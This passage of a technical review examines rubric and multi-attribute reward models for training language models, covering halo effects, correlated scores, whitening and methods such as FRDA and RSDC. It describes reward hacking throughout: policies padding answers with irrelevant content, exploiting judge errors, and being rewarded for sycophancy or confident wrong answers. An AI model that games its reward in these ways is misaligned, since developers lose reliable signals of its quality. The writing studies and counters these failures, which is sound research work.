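Scoring every competency at once is one cause of halo, and developers can test it directly. When Sunkavalli asked for each competency in a separate call, the median halo of six cheap judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six. About half of the measured halo therefore came from producing the scores together. The rest remained even though the judge had no access to its other scores.

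Feuer and colleagues also judged correctness, conciseness and style separately. The scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same, so they concluded that scoring the criteria together did not cause the overlap. The stable ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion, because strong models can outscore weak ones on every criterion even when individual answers score differently from one criterion to another.

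### When the overlap helps

Correlation between attributes can also make a reward model better. People can choose the better of two answers more cheaply than they can rate both on five attributes, so datasets of choices are much larger. If both kinds of data reflect some of the same quality, a network can use the choices to improve its attribute scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network with a preference head s and a set of attribute heads a, minimizing

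−log σ(s(better) − s(worse)) + ‖a − ratings‖²

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The first term rewards the network for ranking the better answer higher, and the second for predicting the attribute ratings.

In a 7-billion-parameter network trained on both 40,000 choices and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the average of the attribute heads scored 79.9 on RewardBench, a test of picking the better answer. Heads trained on the ratings alone scored 66.0. The preference head also improved, from 64.2 to 71.0 in a 2-billion-parameter network. When the team trained policies with PPO against an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual, but it kept rising when they used the jointly trained preference head.

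The team explains this with a theorem. If the two kinds of data are positively correlated in a certain sense, then for every answer

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

for some constants c and ε that are not negative. A high preference score then guarantees a reasonable average across the attributes, even if nobody looks at the attribute heads. But the theorem also assumes that the network's internal numbers are bounded, and in that case some ε always makes the inequality true. The guarantee means something only if ε is small.

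The theorem also covers only the average attribute score, and it guarantees only a minimum for that average. If c is 0.5 and ε is 0.6, preference scores of 2 and 3 guarantee averages of at least 0.4 and 0.9. The actual averages could be 1.5 and 1.0, so the answer with the higher preference score could still be worse on the attributes. An answer can also have a high average but score poorly on one attribute, and the theorem doesn't cover qualities that nobody rated. The gold score in the experiments came from another model of general human preference, so the results show that joint training improves the general-quality signal, but not that it protects qualities outside that signal.

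### A quality the five attributes may miss

Itemized rewards can miss how well an answer suits a particular person. For *PersonaFeedback* (2025), Tao, Zhu and colleagues built 8,298 test cases, each with a described user, a question and two answers. People had chosen the answer that fitted the user better and was more helpful. The researchers scored the answers with a reward model that rates each of the five HelpSteer2 attributes separately, and found little correlation between any of the five scores and the human choice. They conclude that personalization is a separate quality that these attributes don't capture.

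Their other results support a weaker conclusion. On questions written for a specific user, each head by itself gave the chosen answer the higher score in 68–70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This is compatible with the low correlations, because a correlation over all answers also includes differences between questions, while each test case compares two answers to the same question. People chose partly for helpfulness, so the heads could score the chosen answer higher without measuring how well it fit the user.

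The five heads have similar success rates. Human ratings of verbosity are almost unrelated to helpfulness, yet the verbosity head picked the chosen answer as often as the helpfulness head did. The heads' scores may reflect a common signal, although equal success rates don't prove that the heads succeed on the same cases. In the easy cases, where one answer was often generic, the verbosity head had the highest success rate, 84%, perhaps because tailoring an answer adds detail.

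On the hard cases, the five heads dropped to 61–65%. The best reward model Tao and colleagues tested, which did not have the five heads, reached 70% there, about as high as the chatbots they tested. The people who made the choices agreed only moderately on these cases, so some of the heads' failures reflect disagreement about which answer suited the user.

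## What correlated scores hide during training

A developer who sees five attribute scores rise during training may take them for five separate signs of progress. If the scores are correlated strongly enough, together they provide little more evidence than one score would. When Feuer and colleagues compared models, most pairs of their five criteria had rank correlations above 0.93.

### Counting the dimensions

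First rescale each score to a variance of 1, so that the five have a total variance of 5. Then look for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from answer to answer, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first component. The next component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on up to five. The variances of the components are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. When all K scores correlate equally, at ρ, the first component is in effect their average, and

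largest eigenvalue = 1 + (K − 1)ρ

each of the others = 1 − ρ

With five scores and ρ = 0.93, the largest eigenvalue is 4.72 and the other four are 0.07 each, so the first component accounts for 4.72 / 5 = 94% of the variance.

The effective number of dimensions expresses the same overlap as a count. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, defines it as the number of uncorrelated dimensions, all with equal variance, that would produce the same overall pattern of covariation. One common index is

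n = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares)

The effective number of dimensions is 5 for five uncorrelated scores and 1 for five identical ones. For these scores it is 25 / 22.3 = 1.12. This index gives extra weight to large eigenvalues, so Del Giudice treats it as a conservative estimate. An alternative index based on entropy gives 1.34. For comparison, 30 narrow personality traits measured in more than 600,000 Americans have 10.8 effective dimensions by the first index and 17.5 by the second.

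Adding more attributes barely helps if they overlap as much as the old ones. A study of neurons, *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, writes the same index in terms of pairwise covariances. For rescaled scores it becomes

n = K / (1 + (K − 1) × average squared correlation)

Nineteen scores that all correlate at 0.93 have 1.15 effective dimensions, and no list of such scores, however long, can exceed 1.16.

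The overlap also makes all the scores more likely to rise together by chance. Suppose training has stopped helping, so that each score is as likely to fall as to rise between two checkpoints. Five independent scores would all rise 3% of the time. If the changes in the scores instead follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.93, all five would rise about 38% of the time, compared with 50% for a single score.

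The figure of 1.12 effective dimensions is probably too low for GRPO's updates, which compare individual answers. The factor loadings that Feuer and colleagues found in GPT-4o's single judgments imply about 2.5 for the same five criteria. A developer's charts show averages over many prompts, and these may correlate more strongly across criteria. But checkpoints of one policy differ much less than the models whose scores correlated at 0.93, and nobody has shown that the checkpoints' averages correlate that strongly.

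### A decline behind a rising score

If five scores correlate at 0.93 because of a single common cause, each of them has the form

score = √0.93 × general quality + √0.07 × specific part

General quality and the specific parts each have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. Two scores share only general quality, so their correlation is √0.93 × √0.93 = 0.93.

Suppose that one of the scores is for style, and that training raises general quality by 0.5 standard deviations while the specific part of style falls by 1. The style score changes by

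0.964 × 0.5 − 0.265 × 1 = +0.22

The part specific to style could fall by as much as 1.8 before the style score stopped rising. If the parts specific to the other four scores don't change, those scores each rise by 0.48, so the only visible sign of trouble is that the style score rises more slowly than the rest.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on what the general part consists of. If better answers do have better style, then style has improved by 0.22, though by less than the other scores would predict. If the general part is a halo effect, the judge's overall impression of an answer is affecting its style score. Only the specific part then measures style, and it has fallen by one standard deviation. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

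### A flat style score in chat training

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) looked for such a decline in a real training run. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 600 steps on 6,400 chat prompts from RubricHub, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Another model sorted every rubric criterion into one of five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety boundary. An answer's score on a dimension is the share of that dimension's total weight that it earns.

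The total rubric reward kept rising. The policy's score on Arena-Hard, which compares whole answers, rose from 61.8 before training to a peak of 70.8, then averaged 67.4 over steps 400 to 600. That was still better than the base model, but the policy had lost about a third of its gain. Meanwhile, the score for communication style stayed roughly flat.

Xia and colleagues then removed the overlap between the five dimensions and found that communication style had clearly declined, as had factual reliability. In the training samples behind the decline in style, they found answers that listed irrelevant or redundant content to satisfy more criteria, which made them less readable and concise.

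The score on the conciseness criteria, plotted separately, also fell steadily. These criteria carry 33.37% of the weight in communication style, so the total for that dimension could stay flat if other scores rose. For example, a 5-point rise in everything else in the dimension would cancel out a 10-point fall in conciseness.

The separate conciseness score is the stronger evidence because it needs no statistical correction. It also comes from the same judge that supplied the reward. Training tends to exploit that judge's errors to raise scores, so judge error is unlikely to explain a drop. The average answer length on Arena-Hard also grew by 38% between steps 400 and 600, which is consistent with a loss of conciseness. For factual reliability, the paper reports the corrected decline but no separate check.

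### Whitening, step by step

The correction that Xia and colleagues used is Cholesky whitening. Whitening turns a set of correlated scores into uncorrelated ones, each with a variance of 1. The Cholesky version works through the scores in a fixed order:

1. Center every score on its average.
2. Keep the first score, divided by its standard deviation.
3. Predict the second score from the first by linear regression, subtract the prediction, and divide what remains by its standard deviation.
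4. Do the same for each later score, using all the earlier ones to predict it.

In matrix form, Σ holds the variances and covariances of the scores v. One factors it as Σ = LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal, and computes u = L⁻¹v. For two scores that already have a variance of 1, this gives

u₁ = v₁

u₂ = (v₂ − ρv₁) / √(1 − ρ²)

If style is placed last in the example with five scores, the regression gives each of the other four scores a weight of 0.245. Those scores each rose by 0.48, so the regression predicts that style will rise by 0.47. Style rose by only 0.22, which is 0.26 less than predicted. The part of style that the regression doesn't predict has a standard deviation of 0.295, so whitened style falls by 0.87. This is close to the true fall of 1 in the part specific to style.

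However, the result depends on the order. In *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) point out that there are infinitely many whitening methods and that the Cholesky method implicitly assumes an ordering of the variables. For scores that should stay as close as possible to the originals, they recommend ZCA-cor, which treats all variables alike. The table applies different whitening methods to the same change in style.

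| Calculation | Change in style (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Raw score | +0.22 |
| Cholesky, style first | +0.22 |
| Cholesky, style second | −0.63 |
| Cholesky, style last | −0.87 |
| ZCA-cor | −0.60 |

When style comes first, the decline disappears, and the next attribute seems to rise by 0.76 even though its specific part hasn't changed. A whitened score can also correlate only weakly with the original. In a set of flower measurements that Kessy and colleagues whitened, petal length had a correlation of only 0.27 with its Cholesky-whitened version, compared with 0.68 for its ZCA-cor version.

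Xia and colleagues don't state which order of dimensions they used for their diagnosis. If they used the order in which they list them, factual reliability came second, and its decline means only that it fell short of the level predicted from instruction following.

A falling whitened score means that an attribute didn't keep pace with the others, not necessarily that it got worse. Suppose a policy's answers already meet 98% of the safety criteria. The safety score can hardly rise further, and linear regression can't account for that ceiling, so whitened safety will fall as the other scores improve, even if no answer becomes less safe.

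### ArmoRM's correction for length

Wang and colleagues had built a simpler correction into ArmoRM two years earlier. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of its heads were highly correlated with the verbosity head. The gating weights can't be negative, so any mixture of the heads would have favored long answers too. They therefore adjusted each head's score:

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

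Each head has its own λ, chosen so that its adjusted score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. The calculation resembles step 3 of Cholesky whitening with verbosity as the first score, but without the final division.

As a simple example using ordinary correlation, suppose helpfulness and verbosity each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, so λ is 0.6. A long answer with a helpfulness score of 1.0 and a verbosity score of 1.5 has an adjusted helpfulness score of 1.0 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.1. An answer of average length with a helpfulness score of 0.7 stays at 0.7, so it now ranks higher.

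The overlap with verbosity has no obvious source. In HelpSteer's human ratings, verbosity was only weakly correlated with helpfulness. The heads may have learned more of the overlap from data that GPT-4 rated, or from the shared network, which first learned to predict preferences between whole answers.

How well the correction works depends on how closely the reference data resembles the answers a policy later writes. Suppose λ is still 0.6, but the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity on a new set of prompts is 0.3. The adjusted score then has a correlation of −0.3 with verbosity, so it penalizes length. If helpfulness and verbosity instead have a correlation of 0.8, the adjusted score still favors length, with a correlation of 0.32 with verbosity. Training itself can cause such a shift, because the policy moves toward answers that were rare in the reference data.

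Subtracting a multiple of verbosity also misses nonlinear relationships. If helpfulness peaks at a moderate length and falls off equally on both sides, its correlation with length can be zero. The formula then gives a λ of zero and changes nothing, even though helpfulness depends strongly on length.

The heads can also remain highly correlated after adjusting for verbosity. If two heads correlate at 0.93 with each other and each correlates at 0.6 with verbosity, their adjusted correlation is still 0.89. They may share many things besides length.

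### Small remainders and missing qualities

When two scores nearly coincide, subtracting one from the other leaves little, and much of what is left may be error. The average of three HelpSteer2 ratings has a reliability of about 0.92, so about 8% of its variance is error, which is more than the 7% that belongs to the specific part in the example. Dividing by a small standard deviation then magnifies every error, by a factor of 3.4 when style is last among five scores.

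Averaging over many answers reduces random error but doesn't remove a consistent bias. With 500 independent answers, the average of a whitened score has a standard error of about 0.04. But if a policy learns a phrase that makes the judge overrate style by 0.1 standard deviations, the whitened style score rises by 0.34.

Noise also prevents the subtraction from removing all of the general quality. In the example, if two attributes improve only as much as general quality does, the second still appears to gain 0.09 after whitening. Social scientists have the same problem when they try to show that one trait matters separately from another. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that common methods very often detect a separate effect that doesn't exist, because the measures are unreliable.

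Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023), in *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores*, go further and advise against removing shared variance from psychological measures, with rare exceptions, because doing so can distort what the measures mean. They prefer to define and measure each quality so that no subtraction is needed. The separate conciseness score follows that advice, which is another reason to trust it more than the whitened curves.

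No calculation on the scores can reveal a quality that none of them reflects. Multiplying the whitened scores by L recovers the original scores, so whitening only rearranges the information they contain. Answers B and C in the bicarbonate example have the same verdict on every criterion, so their whitened scores are also identical and do not reveal C's made-up paragraph.

### Reading heads left out of training

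Another way to look for hidden losses is to train on some attribute heads and then check the scores from others. Sahu and Wells (2026) did this in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, using ArmoRM and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The model wrote two answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt, and a mixture of two heads determined which one it should prefer. Sahu and Wells then measured five ArmoRM scores on 128 test prompts. Training had used correctness and helpfulness, and they counted honesty, coherence and ArmoRM's overall score as unseen.

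The paper compares two standard methods, DPO and REBEL (which fits the difference in reward between two answers), with robust variants that optimize for the worst case among datasets close to the training data. The standard methods dropped noticeably on scores not used in training, and the robust variants did better. The paper shows these results only as radar charts, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

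The design follows an earlier experiment in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which trained on three different pairs of heads and measured the same five scores. Its robust variants beat ordinary DPO on all five scores for every pair. For one pair, truthfulness and complexity, none of the five scores was a training target, but truthfulness and honesty are closely related, since both heads were trained on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback.

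ArmoRM's overall score also overlaps with the training reward, because it is a weighted sum of all 19 heads, including the two used in training. Honesty and coherence are separate heads, but they read the same frozen network as the trained ones. If the trained score rises by 0.5 standard deviations, a head that correlates with it at 0.93 should rise by about 0.47 without any separate improvement. A rise of only 0.30 would therefore be a shortfall of 0.17, or a fall of 0.45 after whitening, even though it would look like an improvement on a chart. If the correlation were only 0.2, the expected rise would be 0.10, and a rise of 0.30 would be much better evidence that the improvement extended beyond the trained score.

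Longer answers could also raise several heads' scores at once. ArmoRM corrects for verbosity only when it combines these scores into an overall score, and the experiments trained on the uncorrected scores from the individual heads. A policy that only learned to write longer answers might therefore score higher on honesty, coherence, correctness and helpfulness.

A rise in these unseen scores is therefore weak evidence that training has spared other qualities. A fall is more informative, because the overlap with the trained rewards tends to raise the scores. The drops under DPO and REBEL thus give more reason to worry about those methods than the robust variants' gains give to trust the robust variants.

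Sahu and Wells also trained models on ArmoRM's overall score and tested them against human preferences, which are a more independent standard than another head on ArmoRM's network. The test used pairs of existing answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training with DPO shifted probability toward the answer people had chosen in 72.9% of pairs, and the best robust variant did so in 78.0%. But the test measures only the probability the model assigns to existing answers, so the answers it writes itself could still have become less accurate or much longer.

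## Changing the reward to cover missing qualities

Whitened scores and unseen attribute heads can at best reveal that a quality is declining. To stop the decline, developers have to change the reward. ProRubric does this with failure clauses, which name something that makes a group of criteria fail, but whoever writes them has to know what to name. Other methods use the policy's own answers, deliberate attacks on the rubric or a model of overall preference to try to identify what the reward is missing. Some methods only change how much the existing criteria count.

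### New criteria during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, extend the rubric while training is under way. Their method, OnlineRubrics, repeats these steps for every prompt:

1. Take eight answers from the current policy and eight from a control policy, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step.
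2. Show each pair to o3-mini together with the existing rubric. It lists differences the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria.
3. Merge duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. Score the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and update the policy with GRPO.

In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an unneeded remark about solubility in acid. The rubric gives them the same score, while comparing the two answers shows both differences.

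In the bicarbonate example, comparing answers B and C would show that C has an extra paragraph about drug interactions. If o3-mini identifies the paragraph as made up, it can write a criterion against unsupported advice, but otherwise it may write one that rewards covering drug interactions. If every answer contained such a paragraph, the comparison would show no difference on which to base a criterion.

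Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in the policy's update is at most a constant times the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight therefore lowers this limit. They assume that every criterion in the rubric belongs there, so the proof doesn't cover the case where o3-mini adds a bad one.

A 7-billion-parameter policy was trained on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics. The table shows win rates on two benchmarks in which a judge compares whole answers without a rubric.

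| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Rubric plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Rubric plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Rubric plus criteria from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

These tests measure qualities outside the list, since the judge isn't given the elicited criteria. But the gain on AlpacaEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 when adjusted for length, and a fixed set of general criteria does about as well there. (Using the model before training as the control gives 31.5.) In a separate run on expert prompts, the elicited criteria raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 36.2% to 38.1%. None of the tests checked the individual facts in a long answer.

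The new criteria can also repeat the old imbalance. For a chemistry question about making a compound from glyoxal, the method added 13 criteria with a total weight of 43. One, with a weight of 3, rewards a concise answer. Most of the others reward more material, including an economic analysis and advice on scaling up.

### Attacks on the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in the rubric before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, puts a rubric written by a language model through up to seven rounds of attack and repair. In the attack, a model writes an answer intended to meet every criterion but still fail the task, and it names the fault. The attack succeeds only if the grader gives the answer full marks and a quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious. A repair model then revises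 the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer says Paris. An answer that says Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks, so the fix is to add a check on the location.

Rubrics improve more when the attacker writes out bad answers than when it only describes possible faults. The team measured how often rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score. The figure was 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics, 71.7% when the attacker only described faults, and 77.1% with the full method. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so the improvement doesn't come from a much longer list.

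The RubricArmor team also trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 general prompts and scored them on HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used in the rubrics or the training. Qwen3-4B's average over five areas, including accuracy and communication, rose from 35.3 to 37.9 with repaired rubrics and to 36.0 with unrepaired ones. RubricArmor was the only method tested that improved all five areas in all three policies. However, the team set negative scores to zero before averaging, which hides how bad the worst answers are.

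The training was also short, at about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128). Xia and colleagues trained for 600 updates and measured the damage over the last 200. Even the unrepaired rubrics did little harm in 47 updates, so the results show that models learn more from repaired rubrics in a short run, but not that the repairs prevent a later decline.

By default, a single language model serves as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault that it can't detect will survive every round. Each repair also addresses a specific error, so a check on the continent won't catch a wrong population figure. A rubric can't list every possible error, which is the problem Farrow and colleagues found with wrong doses.

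### Clearer wording and checks on the whole answer

A method can revise a rubric throughout training without adding any requirements. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises criteria to make them clearer, and its rules forbid changing what a criterion demands. The revisions are meant to reduce how often judges give credit for content that isn't in the answer. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion and deleted everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 70% of the time. A loose criterion such as "considers the patient's location" makes this error more likely, and might be revised to "asks for the patient's location".

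The part of MetaRubric that does reach unlisted qualities is a pair of checks on the whole answer:

rubric reward = min(rubric score, support) × (1 + Q)/2

Support is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence backs the answer's claims taken together. Q is the lowest of three ratings, for relevance, coherence and concision. Suppose answer C has a rubric score of 0.94, support of 0.7 and a Q of 0.8. Its reward is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, while B, with perfect ratings on both checks, keeps its 0.94. C now loses to B even though no criterion mentions drug interactions. But Fan and Yoon wrote these checks in advance, because they already knew what rubrics tend to leave out, so MetaRubric did not discover them.

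How much the checks help is unclear. All the versions in the component tests kept Q. Removing both the support limit and the evidence checks on individual criteria lowered the HealthBench-Hard accuracy score by 1.2 points. The full method scored 13.0 there with Qwen3-4B, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO and 13.3 for Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant without MetaRubric's changes. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions whose correct answer is yes, no or maybe, the full method reached 78.4%, compared with 72.4% for GRPO and 76.6% for Dr. GRPO. A new policy trained on the final revised rubric scored only 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, so the improved wording can't be the main source of the gain. Each result comes from a single run.

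*Eat Your Precision* (2026) targets padding more directly by adding a precision objective to the usual reward for coverage. In information retrieval, coverage (or recall) is the share of the relevant material that a result contains, and precision is the share of the result that is relevant. If a model adds ten sentences and only two match a criterion, coverage rises and precision falls.

Ordinary rubric training in this study raised the share of satisfied inclusion criteria by 15.0 points and lowered the share of satisfied avoidance criteria by 3.2, similar to what Mahmoud and colleagues had found. With the precision objective, the policy gained nearly as much on inclusion, gained 5.7 points on avoidance, and won more comparisons against the base model. This is good evidence that padding is part of the problem, though the method depends on correctly judging which parts of an answer belong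 in it.

### Equal weight for each dimension

Xia and colleagues propose Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA) for when a rubric mentions the neglected quality but gives it little weight. They sort the criteria into dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, as they did to diagnose the flat style score. FRDA then standardizes the scores on each dimension within the group of answers to one prompt, as GRPO does with the total reward. It averages each answer's standardized scores, weighting equally the dimensions that the prompt's rubric covers, and standardizes the averages again for GRPO.

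The table compares three rules on four invented answers. In the weighted sum, content has nine times the weight of brevity.

| Answer | Content | Brevity | Weighted sum | Plain average | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.55 | −0.11 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.80 | +0.49 |
| S | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.65 | −0.32 |

The weighted sum ranks P first, which is thorough and bloated. FRDA ranks R first, which does reasonably well on both content and brevity. A plain average also ranks R first, but it puts S second despite its poor content, because brevity varies more within this group and dominates the average. In a real run on chat prompts, the plain average did 2.65 points worse on Arena-Hard than the ordinary rubric reward.

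FRDA's gains are largest late in training. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for Qwen3-4B, with separate policies trained for chat, science and medicine.

| Benchmark | Ordinary rubric reward | FRDA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.41 | 72.46 | +5.05 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.71 | 49.70 | +8.99 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.76 | 55.68 | +1.92 |

The gain in medicine is small, and Xia and colleagues point out that the medical rubrics were already the most balanced. The largest gain, on GPQA Diamond, is less certain than it looks because the benchmark has only 198 questions. A single score near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the checkpoints all answer the same questions.

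The total rubric reward rose just as fast under FRDA as under the ordinary reward, so the method doesn't help merely by slowing training down. FRDA also kept the conciseness score higher. Its answers on Arena-Hard were shorter at each checkpoint, but their average length grew by 37% between steps 400 and 600, almost as much as the 38% under the ordinary reward.

Equal weights have their own drawback, because they can give a trivial criterion or a judge's mistake too much influence. If seven of eight answers meet a prompt's only safety criterion, the eighth gets a standardized safety score of −2.65, regardless of how important the criterion is or whether the judge was right.

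Reweighting cannot restore a missing dimension, so answers B and C still tie under FRDA. The gap is typically larger than one paragraph because each prompt's rubric covers only two to five dimensions, and FRDA leaves the others out of the average.

### An overall preference score

Xia and colleagues propose a second method, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), to cover qualities missing from the rubric. It uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on people's and models' choices between whole answers. These choices can reflect qualities that no rubric writer thought of. Adding the preference score directly would reward the listed qualities twice, so RSDC whitens all the scores with the preference score last. This leaves only the part of the preference score that the rubric dimensions don't predict, which RSDC treats as one more dimension.

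| Reward (chat prompts) | Arena-Hard, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|
| Rubric only | 67.41 |
| Preference score only | 77.08 |
| Rubric plus preference score | 78.12 |
| FRDA with the preference score as a dimension | 78.13 |
| RSDC | 79.58 |

Most of the improvement comes from the preference score. Using it alone, without the rubric, gains 9.67 points, and RSDC adds 2.50 more. Arena-Hard measures a judge's preference between whole answers, which is close to what the reward model predicts, so these results provide little evidence about accuracy or any other particular quality. The team tested RSDC only on chat because they had no ready-made preference models for science and medicine.

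The advantage over the fourth row may also have a simpler explanation than the removal of overlap. Suppose there is one rubric dimension v and a preference score p, both standardized, with a correlation of 0.6. The whitened scores add up to

v + (p − 0.6v)/0.8 = 0.25v + 1.25p

The preference score now has five times the weight of the rubric, whereas FRDA would weight them equally. Since the preference score works better by itself, giving it more weight might account for some of the gain, but none of the five runs tested this.

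The extra weight matters because this preference model has biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one in RSDC. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it admitted uncertainty. When the correct answer admitted uncertainty, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Sycophancy and a preference for the writing styles of particular models also persisted, and both resisted the linear correction that worked for simpler biases.

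RSDC removes only what the rubric predicts. Few rubrics have a criterion about admitting uncertainty, so any preference the reward model has for confident answers would mostly stay in the remainder, where dividing by 0.8 makes it a quarter stronger. The remainder mixes missing qualities with the reward model's mistakes, and the calculation cannot separate them.

Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained to avoid favoring long answers, now penalize them, sometimes ranking a short wrong answer above a long correct one. This bias might accidentally help when combined with a rubric that encourages padding, but the fix would be fragile because it depends on two errors canceling out.

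Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such adjustments can make a model worse in other ways. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with the same Skywork model and, in some runs, subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Without the penalty, the policy's accuracy and expressed confidence stayed at the base model's level. The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the harm.

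They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of existing answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another bias, even if the true reward of every answer is known. So developers have to examine what the trained policy writes and track several features at once, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Xia and colleagues tested their trained policy, but for RSDC they report only its Arena-Hard score.

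### Random omission of criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric unchanged but randomly ignore part of it. At each training step, they drop about 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria from the reward and score all answers in the group on the same remaining criteria. This is meant to keep the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion is often left out.

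Omitting criteria at random adds noise to the reward but doesn't change which answers it favors on average. Suppose one answer leads its group by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.25 points on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of omission, both answers keep an average lead of 0.5 points. But the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second, so the training signal favoring the second answer is steadier. The team offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

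Randomly omitting criteria has less effect when some of them are near-duplicates. If three criteria measure the same quality, omitting each one independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A version called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and omits them together.

Rubric Dropout measures hacking by having the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) grade the same answers with the same rubric. The gap between their scores measures judge error, so it can't directly reveal a quality missing from the rubric. The stronger judge's score is more informative because the evaluation rubrics, which came from HealthBench-Hard and the science benchmark ResearchQA, shared no criteria with the training rubrics.

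By that score, dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.4 over steps 400 to 600 with 50% dropout and 50.4 without it. Both runs peaked near step 200, and by step 600 the score had fallen 16.4 points with dropout and 21.5 without. In medicine, the averages were 30.1 with dropout and 28.2 without. At 60% dropout, the medical average was slightly lower than with no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

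The medical gains may be mostly noise. The largest was 3.0 points, with a 4-billion-parameter policy, where a dropout run scored 26.2 and an ordinary run scored 23.2. A second run with the same dropout setting scored 23.1, slightly below the ordinary run.

Xia and colleagues tested dropout without a rubric. In their chat runs, 50% dropout raised the late Arena-Hard average by 2.13 points, less than half of FRDA's gain. Dropout can thus preserve some overall quality, but it can't make up for a criterion the reward never included.

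### Where knowledge of the missing quality comes from

The methods differ most in who or what has to know about the missing quality.

| Method | Who or what must know about it |
|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | A model that sees two answers and recognizes which differences matter |
| RubricArmor | A model that can think up a bad answer and recognize what is wrong with it |
| MetaRubric's whole-answer checks | The designers, before training |
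| Precision objective | Whoever or whatever decides which parts of an answer belong |
| FRDA and Rubric Dropout | The rubric writer, since the quality must already be in the rubric |
| RSDC | The people and models whose choices trained the preference model |

A capable language model can probably judge brevity and relevance, because padding is visible in the text itself. A made-up drug interaction is harder to detect. If the model that compares answers or attacks the rubric treats the false claim as true, it will find nothing to correct, and people choosing between answers may believe the claim too. The Baichuan developers avoided this problem by checking claims against medical sources during training, so neither the policy nor its judge needed to have the relevant knowledge.

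Sycophancy is even harder to address with RSDC, because the method relies on the choices of people who may like flattery. None of these methods rewards variety, which would require scoring a group of answers as a whole.
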